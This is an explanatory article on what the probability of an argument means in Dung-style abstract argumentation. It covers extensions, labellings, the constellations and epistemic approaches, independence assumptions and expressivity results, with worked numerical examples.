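# What the probability of an argument means in abstract argumentation

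## Arguments, attacks and what a probability could measure

Abstract argumentation is a branch of logic and artificial intelligence that models a dispute by recording only which arguments attack which. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced it in 1995. In Dung's theory, a dispute is a graph in which each node is an argument and each arrow is an attack. A formal rule determines which arguments a reasonable person could accept together. The theory contains no numbers, but since 2010 many researchers have attached probabilities to the arguments, writing P(A) = 0.8 for an argument A, for example. This work grew into a field called probabilistic argumentation. Its researchers all use the same probability calculus, but they disagree about what the probability of an argument measures, and what follows from the number depends on that interpretation.

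### Argument graphs

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) starts with a mock exchange between two people whose countries are at war. The first argues that negotiation is impossible because the other government does not recognise theirs (i₁). The second replies that the non-recognition is mutual (a). Each speaker blames the other side, so the two arguments attack each other. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government (i₂), which would justify refusing to recognise it and so attacks the reply. The attacks are i₁ → a, a → i₁ and i₂ → a.

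The theory uses nothing beyond those three arrows. An argument graph is a pair (Ar, att), where Ar is a set of arguments and att is a set of ordered pairs of them; the pair (A, B) belongs to att when A attacks B, written A → B. Dung calls this graph an "argumentation framework". Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, stress that the graph keeps only the identity of each argument and its attacks, and discards everything else, including its origin and structure. In their account, Dung's theory covers only the second of three steps: building arguments and attacks from a body of information, working out which arguments are acceptable, and reading off the conclusions of the accepted ones.

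This abstraction makes the theory general. Dung showed that most of the major formalisms for nonmonotonic reasoning (reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion) are special cases of the theory, and that it also captures solutions from n-person game theory.

### Which arguments can stand together

Three definitions do most of the work. Let S be a set of arguments.

- S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S. This also rules out any argument that attacks itself.
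- S defends an argument A if, for every B that attacks A, some member of S attacks B.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

F(S) denotes the set of all arguments that S defends. A conflict-free set S is admissible exactly when S ⊆ F(S).

Admissibility is a weak requirement because the empty set meets it in every graph. Dung therefore defined several stricter standards. Each is a semantics, a rule that picks out certain sets of arguments, which Dung calls extensions.

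- A complete extension is a conflict-free set with S = F(S): it contains every argument it defends and no others.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

Grounded semantics is the most cautious, accepting only the arguments that belong to every complete extension. Preferred semantics accepts as much as possible, and stable semantics requires every argument to be either accepted or attacked by an accepted one. Every stable extension is preferred, and every preferred extension is complete. A graph always has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, but it may have no stable extension. The smallest example is a single argument that attacks itself. Its only admissible set is the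 empty set, which attacks nothing.

The same semantics have a second formulation, which many probabilistic papers use. A labelling gives each argument one of three labels: *in* (accepted), *out* (rejected) or *undecided*. Caminada, in *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation*, imposes two conditions. An argument is *in* if and only if all its attackers are *out*, and it is *out* if and only if at least one attacker is *in*. Whatever satisfies neither description is *undecided*. Caminada proved that the labellings meeting these conditions match the complete extensions one to one. To pass from an extension to its labelling, label the members *in*, label everything they attack *out*, and label the rest *undecided*. The other semantics then come from restricting the complete labellings: the grounded labelling has the most *undecided* arguments, the preferred labellings have maximal sets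 of *in* arguments, and the stable labellings have no *undecided* arguments. ("Most" and "maximal" here refer to inclusion between sets. They do not refer to a head count.)

An argument may be outside an extension either because an accepted argument defeats it or because its status is undecided. The labelling shows this distinction, which an extension leaves implicit.

### The chain and the mutual attack

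Two small graphs show how the definitions behave. The chain C → B → A fits an example from Hunter's (2022) lecture slides, *Introduction to Probabilistic Approaches to Computational Argumentation*. A is the proposal to take the metro home, B is the objection that there is a metro strike, and C is the reply that most trains are still running.

Three arguments give eight sets. Three of those sets contain an attack, namely {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}, which leaves ∅, {A}, {B}, {C} and {A, C} as conflict-free. The set {A} is not admissible, because B attacks A and A does not attack back; {B} fails in the same way against C. The admissible sets are therefore ∅, {C} and {A, C}. Applying F to each of them finds the complete extensions:

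F(∅) = {C}, because C has no attackers and needs no defence.

F({C}) = {A, C}, because C attacks B, the only attacker of A.

F({A, C}) = {A, C}.

{A, C} is the only set S for which F(S) = S, so it is the only complete extension, and therefore the grounded extension and the only preferred one. It is also stable, since B is the only argument outside it and C attacks B. The labelling is C *in*, B *out*, A *in*. A is accepted despite B's attack because C attacks B, which the literature calls reinstatement.

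The mutual attack A ↔ B has no such starting point. Dung illustrates it with the "Nixon diamond", a standard puzzle. A is the argument that Nixon is not a pacifist because he is a Republican, and B is the argument that he is a pacifist because he is a Quaker. The conflict-free sets are ∅, {A} and {B}. All three are admissible, because A and B each defend themselves by attacking the other. All three are also complete, since F(∅) = ∅, F({A}) = {A} and F({B}) = {B}. F({A, B}) = {A, B} also holds, because each argument attacks its own attacker, but {A, B} is not complete because it is not conflict-free.

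| Semantics | Chain C → B → A | Mutual attack A ↔ B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | {A, C} | ∅, {A}, {B} |
| Grounded | {A, C} | ∅ |
| Preferred | {A, C} | {A}, {B} |
| Stable | {A, C} | {A}, {B} |

The three complete labellings of the mutual attack are A *in* with B *out*, B *in* with A *out*, and both *undecided*. Dung's quarrelling negotiators were in this position after their first two arguments. The third argument, i₂, has no attackers, so F(∅) = {i₂}. Because i₂ attacks the reply a, applying F again adds i₁. The first speaker therefore wins under all four semantics, which is how Dung formalises having the last word.

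When a semantics yields several extensions, we must also choose between credulous acceptance, which requires an argument to belong to at least one extension, and sceptical acceptance, which requires it to belong to all of them. In the mutual attack, A is credulously but not sceptically accepted under preferred semantics. The choice of semantics can also change the result. Caminada discusses a graph in which A and B attack each other, both attack C, and C attacks D. Its preferred extensions are {A, D} and {B, D}, so D is sceptically accepted under preferred semantics, but the grounded extension is empty, so D is not accepted under grounded semantics. Neither "D is accepted" nor "the probability that D is accepted" has a definite meaning until we fix the semantics.

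### What the graph leaves out

Riveret, Baroni and colleagues (2017), in *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation*, observe that argumentation systems typically return either one sceptical outcome or a set of credulous alternatives, without any degree of credibility. Hunter makes a similar point about the inputs in his slides, noting that the theory treats all arguments as equal although real arguments are not. At least three different things are missing.

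An argument graph does not represent how likely anything is. People often leave premises unspoken, and a listener may be unsure which of two arguments a speaker had in mind. The graph cannot represent an argument that might be present, so a modeller must either include it or leave it out. Uncertainty can also remain after the graph has been evaluated. *Probabilities on Extensions in Abstract Argumentation*, by Thimm, Baroni and colleagues, describes a patient who can reasonably choose either surgery or a long course of a drug. Each option corresponds to an extension, but the graph does not show which one the patient is likely to choose, even if everyone involved knows that the patient dreads scars.

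Strength of belief is missing as well. In another of Hunter's examples, one friend argues that John has hay fever and so will not enjoy a picnic in a hay field (A), and another argues that John has taken a homeopathic medicine and so will not suffer (B). If B attacks A and nothing attacks B, all four semantics accept B and reject A. But a listener who thinks that homeopathic medicine is just water will believe A and disbelieve B. The modeller could add this objection as a third argument, but audiences do not always voice their objections. A person can also accept something without believing it, and Baroni, Toni and Verheij (2020), in their retrospective on Dung's paper, give the example of a supreme court's decision.

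A probability could also measure how well an argument's premises support its conclusion. In "Birds typically fly, Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies", the conclusion can be false even when both premises are true. How often such an inference fails depends on the premises and conclusion, which abstract argumentation leaves out.

### The event behind the number

Probability theory seems an obvious way to fill all three gaps, but it requires a sample space, which is a set of possible outcomes of which exactly one occurs. An event is a set of outcomes. When the sample space is finite, a probability distribution gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1 so that the numbers sum to 1, and the probability of an event is the sum of the numbers given to its outcomes. When a die is thrown, the outcomes are the six faces, and "the throw is even" is the event {2, 4, 6}.

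For two arguments A and B, a common sample space consists of the four sets {A, B}, {A}, {B} and ∅. Hunter gives them the probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0.1. The probability of a single argument is then the sum over all the sets that contain it:

P(A) = P({A, B}) + P({A}) = 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9

P(B) = P({A, B}) + P({B}) = 0.6 + 0 = 0.6

These are marginal probabilities, because each concerns one argument and ignores the other. The probability that A and B hold together, 0.6, is a joint probability. The joint distribution determines the marginals, but different joint distributions can have the same marginals. For example, giving the four sets probabilities of 0.54, 0.36, 0.06 and 0.04 also produces marginals of 0.9 and 0.6, but makes A and B independent, since 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. With these marginals, the joint probability of A and B could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6. A list of one probability per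 argument therefore contains less information than a joint distribution, and any method that starts from such a list has to add an assumption or work with a range of possible joint probabilities.

The calculation is correct whatever it means for an argument to belong to one of the four sets. The set {A} could be the outcome in which only A has been put forward, the outcome in which only A is acceptable, or the outcome in which a decision-maker settles on the extension {A}. Prakken (2018) points out in *Probabilistic Strength of Arguments with Structure* that probability theory assigns probabilities to the truth of statements or to the outcomes of events, and an argument is in general neither. "The probability of A" is therefore shorthand for the probability of some event involving A, and P(A) = 0.8 has no definite meaning until we specify that event.

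Which probabilities are possible depends on the event being measured. Both arguments of the Nixon diamond can have probability 1 if the event is that somebody has put the argument forward, since people often put forward conflicting arguments, but not if the event is that the argument belongs to the conflict-free set finally chosen. The axioms of probability do not refer to attacks, so they cannot distinguish the two cases. *Probabilistic Argumentation. An Equational Approach* (2015) describes abstract arguments as atoms whose content has yet to be specified, and rejects imposing an arbitrary distribution on them without regard to how the attacks work.

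Some definitions specify the event that the probability measures. *Understanding ProbLog as Probabilistic Argumentation* (2023) adapts an earlier framework for jury trials. Its outcomes are possible worlds, each with its own part of the argument graph, and the event is that the argument belongs to the grounded extension in that world. The evaluation produces the probability of this event, called an acceptance probability, which can differ from a number that a modeller attaches to the same argument at the start.

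In an older dispute, statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether a probability is a long-run frequency or a rational degree of belief. Riveret and colleagues set that dispute aside, and Prakken intends the 2018 account to work under either view. Settling it would not determine which event P(A) is the probability of, because both views can apply to the presence of an argument in a debate and to the truth of its premises.

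Researchers have given four main answers to the question of what the event is when P(A) = 0.8.

- In the constellations approach, which goes back to Dung and Thang (2010), in *Towards (Probabilistic) Argumentation for Jury-based Dispute Resolution*, and to work by Li, Oren and Norman in 2011, the event is that A is really in the argument graph.
- In the epistemic approach, which Thimm proposed in 2012 and Hunter developed in 2013, the graph is fixed and 0.8 is an agent's degree of belief that A is acceptable, or, as Hunter and Thimm (2018), in *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information*, put it, that its premises and the derivation of its claim are valid.
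- With probabilities on extensions, which Thimm, Baroni, Giacomin and Vicig introduced in 2017, the graph is again fixed and the event is that the extension finally selected contains A.
- For intrinsic strength, which Hunter defined in 2013 for arguments in classical logic and Prakken extended in 2018 to arguments with fallible inferences, the event is that the statements making up A are all true together.

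Terminology is not fully consistent across the literature. Prakken distinguishes uncertainty in an argument from uncertainty about it, and treats the epistemic approach as arguably a case of uncertainty in an argument, which groups it with intrinsic strength. But intrinsic strength has to be calculated from an argument's contents, while a degree of belief can be assigned to an argument whose contents nobody has written down.

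## Probability that an argument is present in the debate

A modeller can often list every argument that might matter to a dispute without knowing which ones are part of it. The constellations approach uses probability to represent this uncertainty, and can do the same for uncertainty about attacks. The modeller then applies Dung's semantics to each possible graph as if that graph were certain, and weights each result by the probability of that graph.

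### Judge, jury and possible worlds

The approach began with Dung and Thang's model of a trial, which divides the work between the judge and the jury. The judge rules on the law and decides which arguments the parties may present. These arguments and their attacks form an ordinary argument graph. The jurors, who rule on the facts, decide how much weight the arguments deserve. Each juror has a separate probability space, which is a set of possible worlds with a probability for each. Dung (2014) explains in *Argumentation for Practical Reasoning* that probabilities are added because logic alone cannot deal with quantitative uncertainty.

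In an invented case, a landlord argues that a tenant broke a window and must pay for it (A). A neighbour testifies that a storm broke the window, which gives the tenant an argument B that attacks A. The judge admits both. One juror doubts the neighbour, so B is present only in worlds with a total probability of 0.3. Grounded semantics accepts A in all the other worlds, so A's acceptance probability for this juror is 0.7. For a second juror, who trusts the neighbour, B is present in worlds with a total probability of 0.8, so A's acceptance probability is 0.2. The jurors disagree even though they share a graph and a body of law, which is why, according to Riveret and colleagues, every juror has a different probability space.

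Dung and Thang construct their arguments from rules that carry probabilities. In 2011, Li, Oren and Norman instead assigned probabilities directly to each argument and each attack. They treated the presence of each as an independent event and calculated the probability of every possible graph from these probabilities. Many later papers start from this version. *Formulating Semantics of Probabilistic Argumentation by Characterizing Subgraphs* (2016) defines an argument's probability as the likelihood that the argument appears in the graph.

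### What the true graph can be

In a 2013 paper that Riveret and colleagues quote, Hunter treats the subgraphs of an argument graph as a sample space in which one subgraph is the "true" graph. The word "true" needs an interpretation here because a graph is not true or false in the way a statement is. The literature contains at least three interpretations.

On one reading, the true graph is the one another person has in mind. Polberg and Hunter, in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), describe the probability of a subgraph as the chance that it is the agent's actual argument graph, and say that it can model which arguments and attacks the agent is aware of. A speaker preparing for a debate is uncertain in this way about the listeners. Grossi and van der Hoek, in *Uncertainty in Abstract Argument Games* (2012), give the example of two politicians debating before a heterogeneous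 audience.

Another reading concerns partly stated arguments, which logicians call enthymemes. In one of Hunter's examples, Paul tries to persuade Olga that they should buy a particular car, and Olga objects that it is very fast and that very fast cars are unsafe. Suppose Olga had said only "It is a very fast car". Paul could complete her argument with the premise that fast cars are unsafe (argument X) or that they cost a lot to insure (argument Y). Either would attack his own argument. The true graph contains the argument Olga meant, and Paul may give X a probability of 0.7 and Y a probability of 0.3.

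In the 2013 paper, Hunter adopts the justification perspective, in which P(A) is the probability that A is a justified point, meaning that it deserves a place in the debate. Hunter distinguishes this from a premises perspective, in which the probability of an argument depends on how likely its premises are to be true. The two probabilities can differ, since a well-made argument may deserve a place in the debate even if its premises are doubtful.

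These readings call for different evidence. We could find out what a listener is aware of by asking them or studying earlier conversations, but neither would tell us whether a point is justified. The readings also change what an acceptance probability of 0.63 means. If the true graph is the listener's, it is the chance that the listener will accept A after reasoning correctly from the arguments they know, which could be high simply because they have never heard the best objection. If the true graph contains the justified points, it is the chance that A survives every justified objection.

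### From probabilities to acceptance

Suppose for now that only the arguments are uncertain. A subgraph H then consists of some of the arguments in the full graph, together with all the attacks between them. Under independence, its probability is the product

P(H) = ∏ P(A) over the arguments A in H × ∏ (1 − P(A)) over the arguments A not in H.

A graph with n arguments has 2ⁿ such subgraphs, and their probabilities sum to 1. To obtain the acceptance probability of A, choose a semantics, find the subgraphs in which it accepts A, and add up their probabilities:

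P(A is accepted) = ∑ P(H) over the subgraphs H in which the semantics accepts A.

Take the graph B → A, with P(A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.3.

| Subgraph | Probability | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|
| B → A | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | {B} |
| A alone | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | {A} |
| B alone | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | {B} |
| no arguments | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | ∅ |

Only the second row has A in its grounded extension, so A's acceptance probability is 0.63. B has no attackers, so it is accepted whenever it is present, which happens with probability 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.3.

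The remaining 0.37 consists of a 0.27 probability that A is present and loses to B, and a 0.10 probability that A is absent. Some labelling systems give absent arguments a separate label.

A's acceptance probability of 0.63 depends on the attacks, but its initial probability of 0.9 does not. Riveret and colleagues quote a related definition in which P(A) is the probability that A holds "in isolation, before the dialectical process starts". P(A) = 0.9 therefore does not mean that A will probably be accepted. If B had a probability of 1, A would never be accepted, but P(A) would still be 0.9.

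Reinstatement works as it does in an ordinary graph. If we add an argument C that attacks B, with P(C) = 0.5, then A, when present, is defeated only if B is present and C is absent, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A's acceptance probability therefore rises from 0.63 to 0.9 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.765, although P(A) and P(B) have not changed.

The choice of semantics still matters, and the probabilities of extensions can sum to more than 1 if the semantics allows several extensions. If A and B attack each other and are both certain to be present, there is one possible graph, and {A} and {B} are both preferred extensions of it. Riveret and colleagues use an example of this form to point out that each set then has probability 1 of being a preferred extension. Each probability is 1 because the constellations approach measures uncertainty about the graph, and this graph is certain. The two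 probabilities sum to 2 because the events are not mutually exclusive.

### Uncertain attacks

Li, Oren and Norman also allow for doubt about whether one argument attacks another. In their model, each attack has a probability of being present when both of its arguments are. The probability of a subgraph then includes another factor for each possible attack between its arguments. This factor is the attack's probability if the subgraph includes the attack, and 1 minus that probability if it does not.

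In the earlier example B → A, with P(A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.3, the attack can also be given a probability, say 0.5. Both arguments are present with probability 0.27, and in half of those cases the attack is missing and A wins. A's acceptance probability is therefore 0.63 + 0.135 = 0.765. Adding the counterargument C with P(C) = 0.5 gives the same result, because both changes block B's attack half the time. However, C also defeats B itself, which halves B's acceptance probability to 0.15, while a missing attack leaves it at 0.3.

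Polberg and Hunter describe two special cases. If only the arguments are uncertain, every subgraph with positive probability keeps all the attacks between its arguments. If only the attacks are uncertain, every such subgraph contains all the arguments.

Some systems do not need uncertain attacks. In the system of Riveret and colleagues, the contents of two arguments determine whether one attacks the other, so whether the attack exists is certain once both arguments are present. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (Proietti and Yuste-Ginel, 2026) proves a similar result for ASPIC+, a widely used system that builds arguments step by step from premises and inference rules. However uncertain the premises or rules are, the attacks between two given arguments are the same in every possible graph that contains both.

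Other kinds of doubt do make attacks uncertain. ASPIC+ disregards some attacks when the attacker is weaker than its target, so a modeller who is unsure which argument is stronger is also unsure whether the attack succeeds. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks*, a 2026 paper on such uncertain preferences, therefore uses graphs with uncertain attacks. Doubt about which statements conflict also makes attacks uncertain.

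The division also depends on what counts as one argument. In assumption-based argumentation, where every attack targets an assumption, an argument can be either a particular derivation or just a set of assumptions. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel note that an uncertain rule produces uncertain arguments on the first definition and uncertain attacks on the second. Losing a rule removes any derivation that uses it, whereas a set of assumptions remains but may no longer be able to derive the conclusion with which it attacked.

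### Hunter's four subgraphs

A modeller can also assign probabilities directly to subgraphs instead of to arguments and attacks. Hunter does this for the graph A ↔ B ← C, in which A and B attack each other and C attacks B. Four subgraphs have a probability of 0.25 each. All four contain A, but they differ in whether B and C are present. Under grounded semantics, A is accepted in every subgraph except the one with only A and B, where the grounded extension is empty because A and B attack each other and C is not there to attack B. The acceptance probabilities are therefore 0.75 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C.

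These weights happen to agree with the product formula. If A is certain and B and C are independent, each with probability 0.5, every subgraph receives 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But B and C could each have probability 0.5 without being independent. The table compares Hunter's distribution with two others that keep these probabilities for B and C.

| Subgraph | Grounded extension | Independent (Hunter) | B and C always together | Exactly one of B and C |
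|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ↔ B ← C | {A, C} | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and C | {A, C} | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A ↔ B | ∅ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A alone | {A} | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Acceptance probability of A | | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |

C helps A only when B is present. A is always accepted if C appears whenever B does, but C doesn't help A if it appears only in debates without B. The probabilities of the individual arguments are the same in all three columns, yet A's acceptance probability ranges from 0.5 to 1. The product formula's result therefore depends on its assumption of independence, which needs to be justified.

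### Are arguments independent?

Hunter's defence rests on the justification perspective. In the passage that Riveret and colleagues quote, Hunter argues that learning that one argument is a justified point does not change the probability that another is. This is plausible when the arguments deal with separate matters, such as an objection to a car's price and an objection to its brakes. The defence also allows for conflict, since two opposing arguments can both be justified points. The semantics then resolves the conflict, so building it into the probabilities as well would count it twice.

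Riveret and colleagues object that an argument cannot be present without its subarguments, which are the arguments for the intermediate conclusions it uses. The probability that an argument is present therefore cannot exceed the probability that any one of its subarguments is present. They propose this as a basic requirement for every version of the constellations approach. A model that assigns probabilities to arguments freely can violate this requirement. Even if the individual probabilities satisfy it, multiplying them will give wrong results.

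Their example concerns a scientist who depends on a program running on a distant machine, which has a solar panel and a battery. The scientist considers five arguments:

- B1: there is no solar power.
- B2: there is no battery power.
- B: there is neither solar nor battery power, so the machine has no power.
- C: nothing shows that the machine lacks power, so the program is running.
- D: the program is not running.

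B attacks C, and C and D attack each other. B1 and B2 are subarguments of B. There is no solar power at night, so the rule behind B1 applies with probability 0.5. One expert in five argues that the battery cannot provide power, so the rule behind B2 has probability 0.2. The other rules are certain. If the two uncertain rules are independent, there are four cases: neither B1 nor B2 is present (0.4), only B1 is (0.4), only B2 is (0.1), or both are (0.1). B can be constructed only in the last case, so P(B) = 0.1. In that case, grounded semantics accepts B and D and rejects C. In the other three cases, which have a total probability of 0.9, C and D are both undecided.

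Suppose we treat B1, B2 and B as independent, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability that all three are present is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01 instead of the correct 0.1. This leaves a probability of 0.09 that B is present without at least one of its subarguments, which is impossible. The distribution still gives D the correct acceptance probability of 0.1, because D's status depends only on whether B is present.

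Assuming independence causes a larger error when several arguments with a common source attack the same target. Suppose that A has a probability of 0.9 and that two arguments, each with a probability of 0.3, attack it. Both rest on the testimony of a single witness, so they are present or absent together. A is accepted when it is present and the witness's arguments are not, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The product formula gives 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441. If a lawyer divided the same testimony into ten arguments, the formula would give 0.9 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.025, even though the lawyer had added no evidence.

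Riveret and colleagues trace the disagreement to the way Hunter builds arguments. In classical logic, an argument is a pair ⟨Φ, α⟩, where Φ is a minimal consistent set of formulas that entails the claim α. Each pair is self-contained, and the definition does not mention subarguments, but one pair's premises can include another's. Hunter's slides contain the arguments ⟨{a, a → b}, b⟩ and ⟨{a, a → b, b → c}, c⟩, where the arrow means "if … then". The second has all the premises of the first, plus b → c. Riveret and colleagues say it "may appear problematic" to treat the appearance of such arguments as independent.

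Hunter could reply that being a justified point is a property of a whole contribution to a debate, and that an audience might admit the longer argument but not the shorter one. He could make this reply only in the justification perspective. In the premises perspective, two arguments that share an uncertain premise are normally dependent. Independence is also doubtful for awareness, because a listener who knows one technical objection to a proposal has probably heard others from the same source.

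The independence assumption is false for half-stated arguments. Olga meant either X or Y, so exactly one of them is in the true graph. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the product formula gives 0.21 to the graph with both arguments and 0.21 to the graph with neither, so 42% of the total probability goes to graphs that Paul knows are wrong. Whichever argument Olga meant attacks Paul's argument for buying the car, so the acceptance probability of Paul's argument should be 0. The formula gives 0.21 when Paul's argument is certain to be present.

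### Doing without independence

The most general remedy is a probability distribution over whole subgraphs, as in Hunter's four-subgraph example. *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach* (2024) defines a probabilistic argumentation framework this way and treats independence as a special case. Paul can give a probability of 0.7 to the graph with X, 0.3 to the graph with Y and 0 to the others. Dung and Thang's possible worlds allow the same freedom.

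The probabilities are hard to obtain. Ten uncertain arguments give 1,024 subgraphs, so the modeller needs 1,023 probabilities (the last follows from the rest), whereas the product formula needs ten. Few people have opinions that detailed. Hunter and Noor (2020), in *Aggregation of Perspectives Using the Constellations Approach to Probabilistic Argumentation*, use people's perspectives on the structure of the graph as data and propose ways to combine them into the distribution that best reflects them. This suits cases in which many people have commented on the same issue, as reviewers of a product do, but it helps less with a single conversation. Dropping independence also makes the computation harder.

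Another remedy attaches the probabilities to the rules from which arguments are built. Rienstra's *Towards a probabilistic Dung-style argumentation system* extends ASPIC, the predecessor of ASPIC+, in this way. Each rule can have a probability of being active, and an argument's probability of being active follows from those of its rules. The solar-panel example works the same way. Its two uncertain rules are independent, but its arguments are not, because B is present exactly when B1 and B2 both are. No further condition is needed to ensure this. Riveret and colleagues do not require even the rules to be independent. They start from a probability distribution over sets of rules, and an argument's probability of being present is the total probability of the sets that contain all its rules.

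This approach also handles the lawyer's ten arguments. All of them depend on the rule that carries the witness's testimony, so they are either all present or all absent, and A's acceptance probability stays at 0.63 however many there are. But the modeller must know what the arguments contain, and abstract argumentation was attractive partly because it did not require this.

Some systems try to record only as much of the arguments' contents as they need. Riveret and colleagues use a "semi-abstract" graph with a second kind of arrow, from each subargument to the arguments built directly on it. An attack on a subargument then counts as an attack on everything built on it. *Subargument Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) also represents direct attacks and subargument relations separately, but uses the semantics to determine how a conflict spreads. Probabilistic evidential argumentation frameworks,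 which Riveret and colleagues also discuss, use a support relation instead. A special argument represents the evidence, and each support link has a probability.

A modeller who knows only the individual probabilities can also calculate a range without assuming anything about how the arguments are related. Fazzinga, Flesca and Furfaro developed this approach. Suppose B attacks A, and A has probability 0.9 and B has probability 0.3. The probability that both are present is at least 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2 and at most 0.3. A is accepted when it is present without B, so its acceptance probability is 0.9 minus the probability that both are present, which is between 0.6 and 0.7. This range is narrow, so assuming independence, which gives 0.63, hardly matters here. In Hunter's three-argument graph, the range for A runs from 0.5 to 1. The width of the range measures how much a single answer depends on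 the independence assumption. A wide range avoids unsupported assumptions but can be useless for a decision, and narrowing it requires learning something about how the arguments depend on one another.

### Which graphs can express uncertain rules and premises

If uncertainty about arguments comes from their rules and premises, we can ask which abstract graphs can represent it. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel answer this in their paper on ASPIC+. They treat uncertainty qualitatively, marking each rule or premise as certain or uncertain without assigning probabilities.

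The abstract counterpart is a graph that marks each argument as certain or uncertain. A completion resolves the uncertainty by including all the certain arguments and a subset of the uncertain ones. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if it can produce every set of completions that the other can, ignoring differences in argument names. The comparison does not depend on the choice of semantics.

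Graphs of this simple kind cannot always represent uncertainty about rules or premises. Suppose that p is a certain premise, the rule from p to q is uncertain, and the rule from q to r is certain. The only argument is the one for p unless the uncertain rule is present, in which case there are also arguments for q and r. An abstract graph would have to mark the arguments for q and r as uncertain, because each is sometimes missing. It would then also have completions in which only one of them appears, which cannot occur. A similar example shows the same problem for uncertain premises.

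The solution is to add dependencies of the form "if all the arguments in the set S are present, so is X". Proietti and Yuste-Ginel prove that such dependencies are enough for any ASPIC+ system with uncertain rules or uncertain premises. The translation adds a dependency whenever the arguments in S together use every uncertain rule or premise that X uses. In the example, the arguments for q and r use the same uncertain rule, so if either is present, the other is too.

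Uncertain rules are strictly more expressive than uncertain premises, because a rule with no conditions can replace an uncertain premise, but some sets of completions arise only from uncertain rules. One part of the proof allows any preferences between arguments, and its construction fails for two popular methods of deriving those preferences from the rules and premises. Several of the comparisons also remain open for assumption-based argumentation and for arguments in simple logic, although the dependencies are sufficient there too.

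The theorems contain no numbers, but they apply directly to the product formula, which gives a positive probability to every selection of the arguments whose own probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. The graphs with positive probability are therefore exactly the completions of a simple graph without dependencies. In the example with p, q and r, no choice of probabilities for the three arguments can make the two real possibilities the only ones. If the uncertain rule has a probability of 0.5, those two graphs should have a probability of 0.5 each, but the product formula gives 0.25 to each of four graphs, two of which cannot exist.

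A distribution over whole subgraphs can avoid this by giving the impossible graphs a probability of 0. The dependencies determine which graphs are impossible, but dividing the probability among the rest still requires a distribution over the rules and premises or direct evidence about the graphs.

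## Probability as degree of belief in an argument

An agent can know every argument and attack in a debate and still doubt some of the arguments. The epistemic approach represents this doubt by assigning degrees of belief to the arguments in a fixed graph. Here, P(A) = 0.2 means that the agent thinks A is probably unacceptable, whereas in the constellations approach it would mean that A is probably absent from the graph.

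*A Probabilistic Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (Thimm, 2012) proposed the approach to fill the gap between sceptical and credulous acceptance. In one example, five arguments represent drugs, and an attack represents a bad effect of one drug on another. Under preferred semantics, no drug is accepted sceptically and four are accepted credulously, so a doctor learns little about which to prescribe.

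Thimm interpreted P(A) as the degree of belief that A is in an extension. In their preprint, first released in 2014, Hunter and Thimm instead relate P(A) to A's premises and derivation. An agent can therefore judge an argument by its content, using knowledge that the graph does not contain.

### The 0.5 threshold

The sample space again consists of sets of arguments, and P(A) is the total probability of the sets that contain A. Each set is now one possible answer to the question of which arguments are acceptable.

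Hunter and Thimm turn these beliefs into a labelling. An argument is *in* if P(A) > 0.5, *out* if P(A) < 0.5 and *undecided* if P(A) = 0.5. The *in* arguments form the epistemic extension.

The epistemic extension can differ from every set that Dung's semantics accepts. Suppose A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A. The only admissible set is ∅, because no single argument defends itself against its attacker and every larger set contains an attack. But an agent who gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 has the epistemic extension {A}. Since the graph is symmetrical, the reason for favouring A has to come from what the agent knows about the subject.

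Hunter and Thimm also describe a television viewer who can reconstruct the graph of a debate but cannot reply to the speakers. She may disbelieve an argument that nobody has attacked, because of something she knows about the topic. In the epistemic approach, she can express her degree of belief without stating her objection. She may even give every argument a probability of 0.

The 0.5 threshold treats beliefs of 0.51 and 1 alike, and it can group arguments that the agent never accepts together. Suppose that A, B and C do not attack one another, and that an agent gives a probability of 0.3 to each of {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} and 0.1 to ∅. Each argument has a probability of 0.6, so the epistemic extension is {A, B, C}, even though the agent gives that set a probability of 0. *smProbLog* (2023) objects that a probability above 0.5 "has no special meaning" in a joint distribution over arguments,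 which is the kind of distribution it uses.

### Conditions on belief

So far the attacks have played no part. Hunter and Thimm collect several conditions that connect them to belief.

| Condition | Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | every attack A → B | if P(A) > 0.5, then P(B) ≤ 0.5 |
| Coherent | every attack A → B | P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1 |
| Involutary | every attack A → B | P(A) + P(B) = 1 |
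| Semi-founded | every A without attackers | P(A) ≥ 0.5 |
| Founded | every A without attackers | P(A) = 1 |
| Semi-optimistic | every A with attackers | P(A) ≥ 1 − ∑ P(B) over the attackers B of A |
| Optimistic | every A | P(A) ≥ 1 − ∑ P(B) over the attackers B of A |
| Justifiable | the whole graph | coherent and optimistic |
| Three-valued ("ternary") | every A | P(A) is 0, 0.5 or 1 |

Whether a reasonable person has to satisfy any of them is a separate question. Coherence here is unrelated to de Finetti's coherence, which means avoiding bets that are sure to lose.

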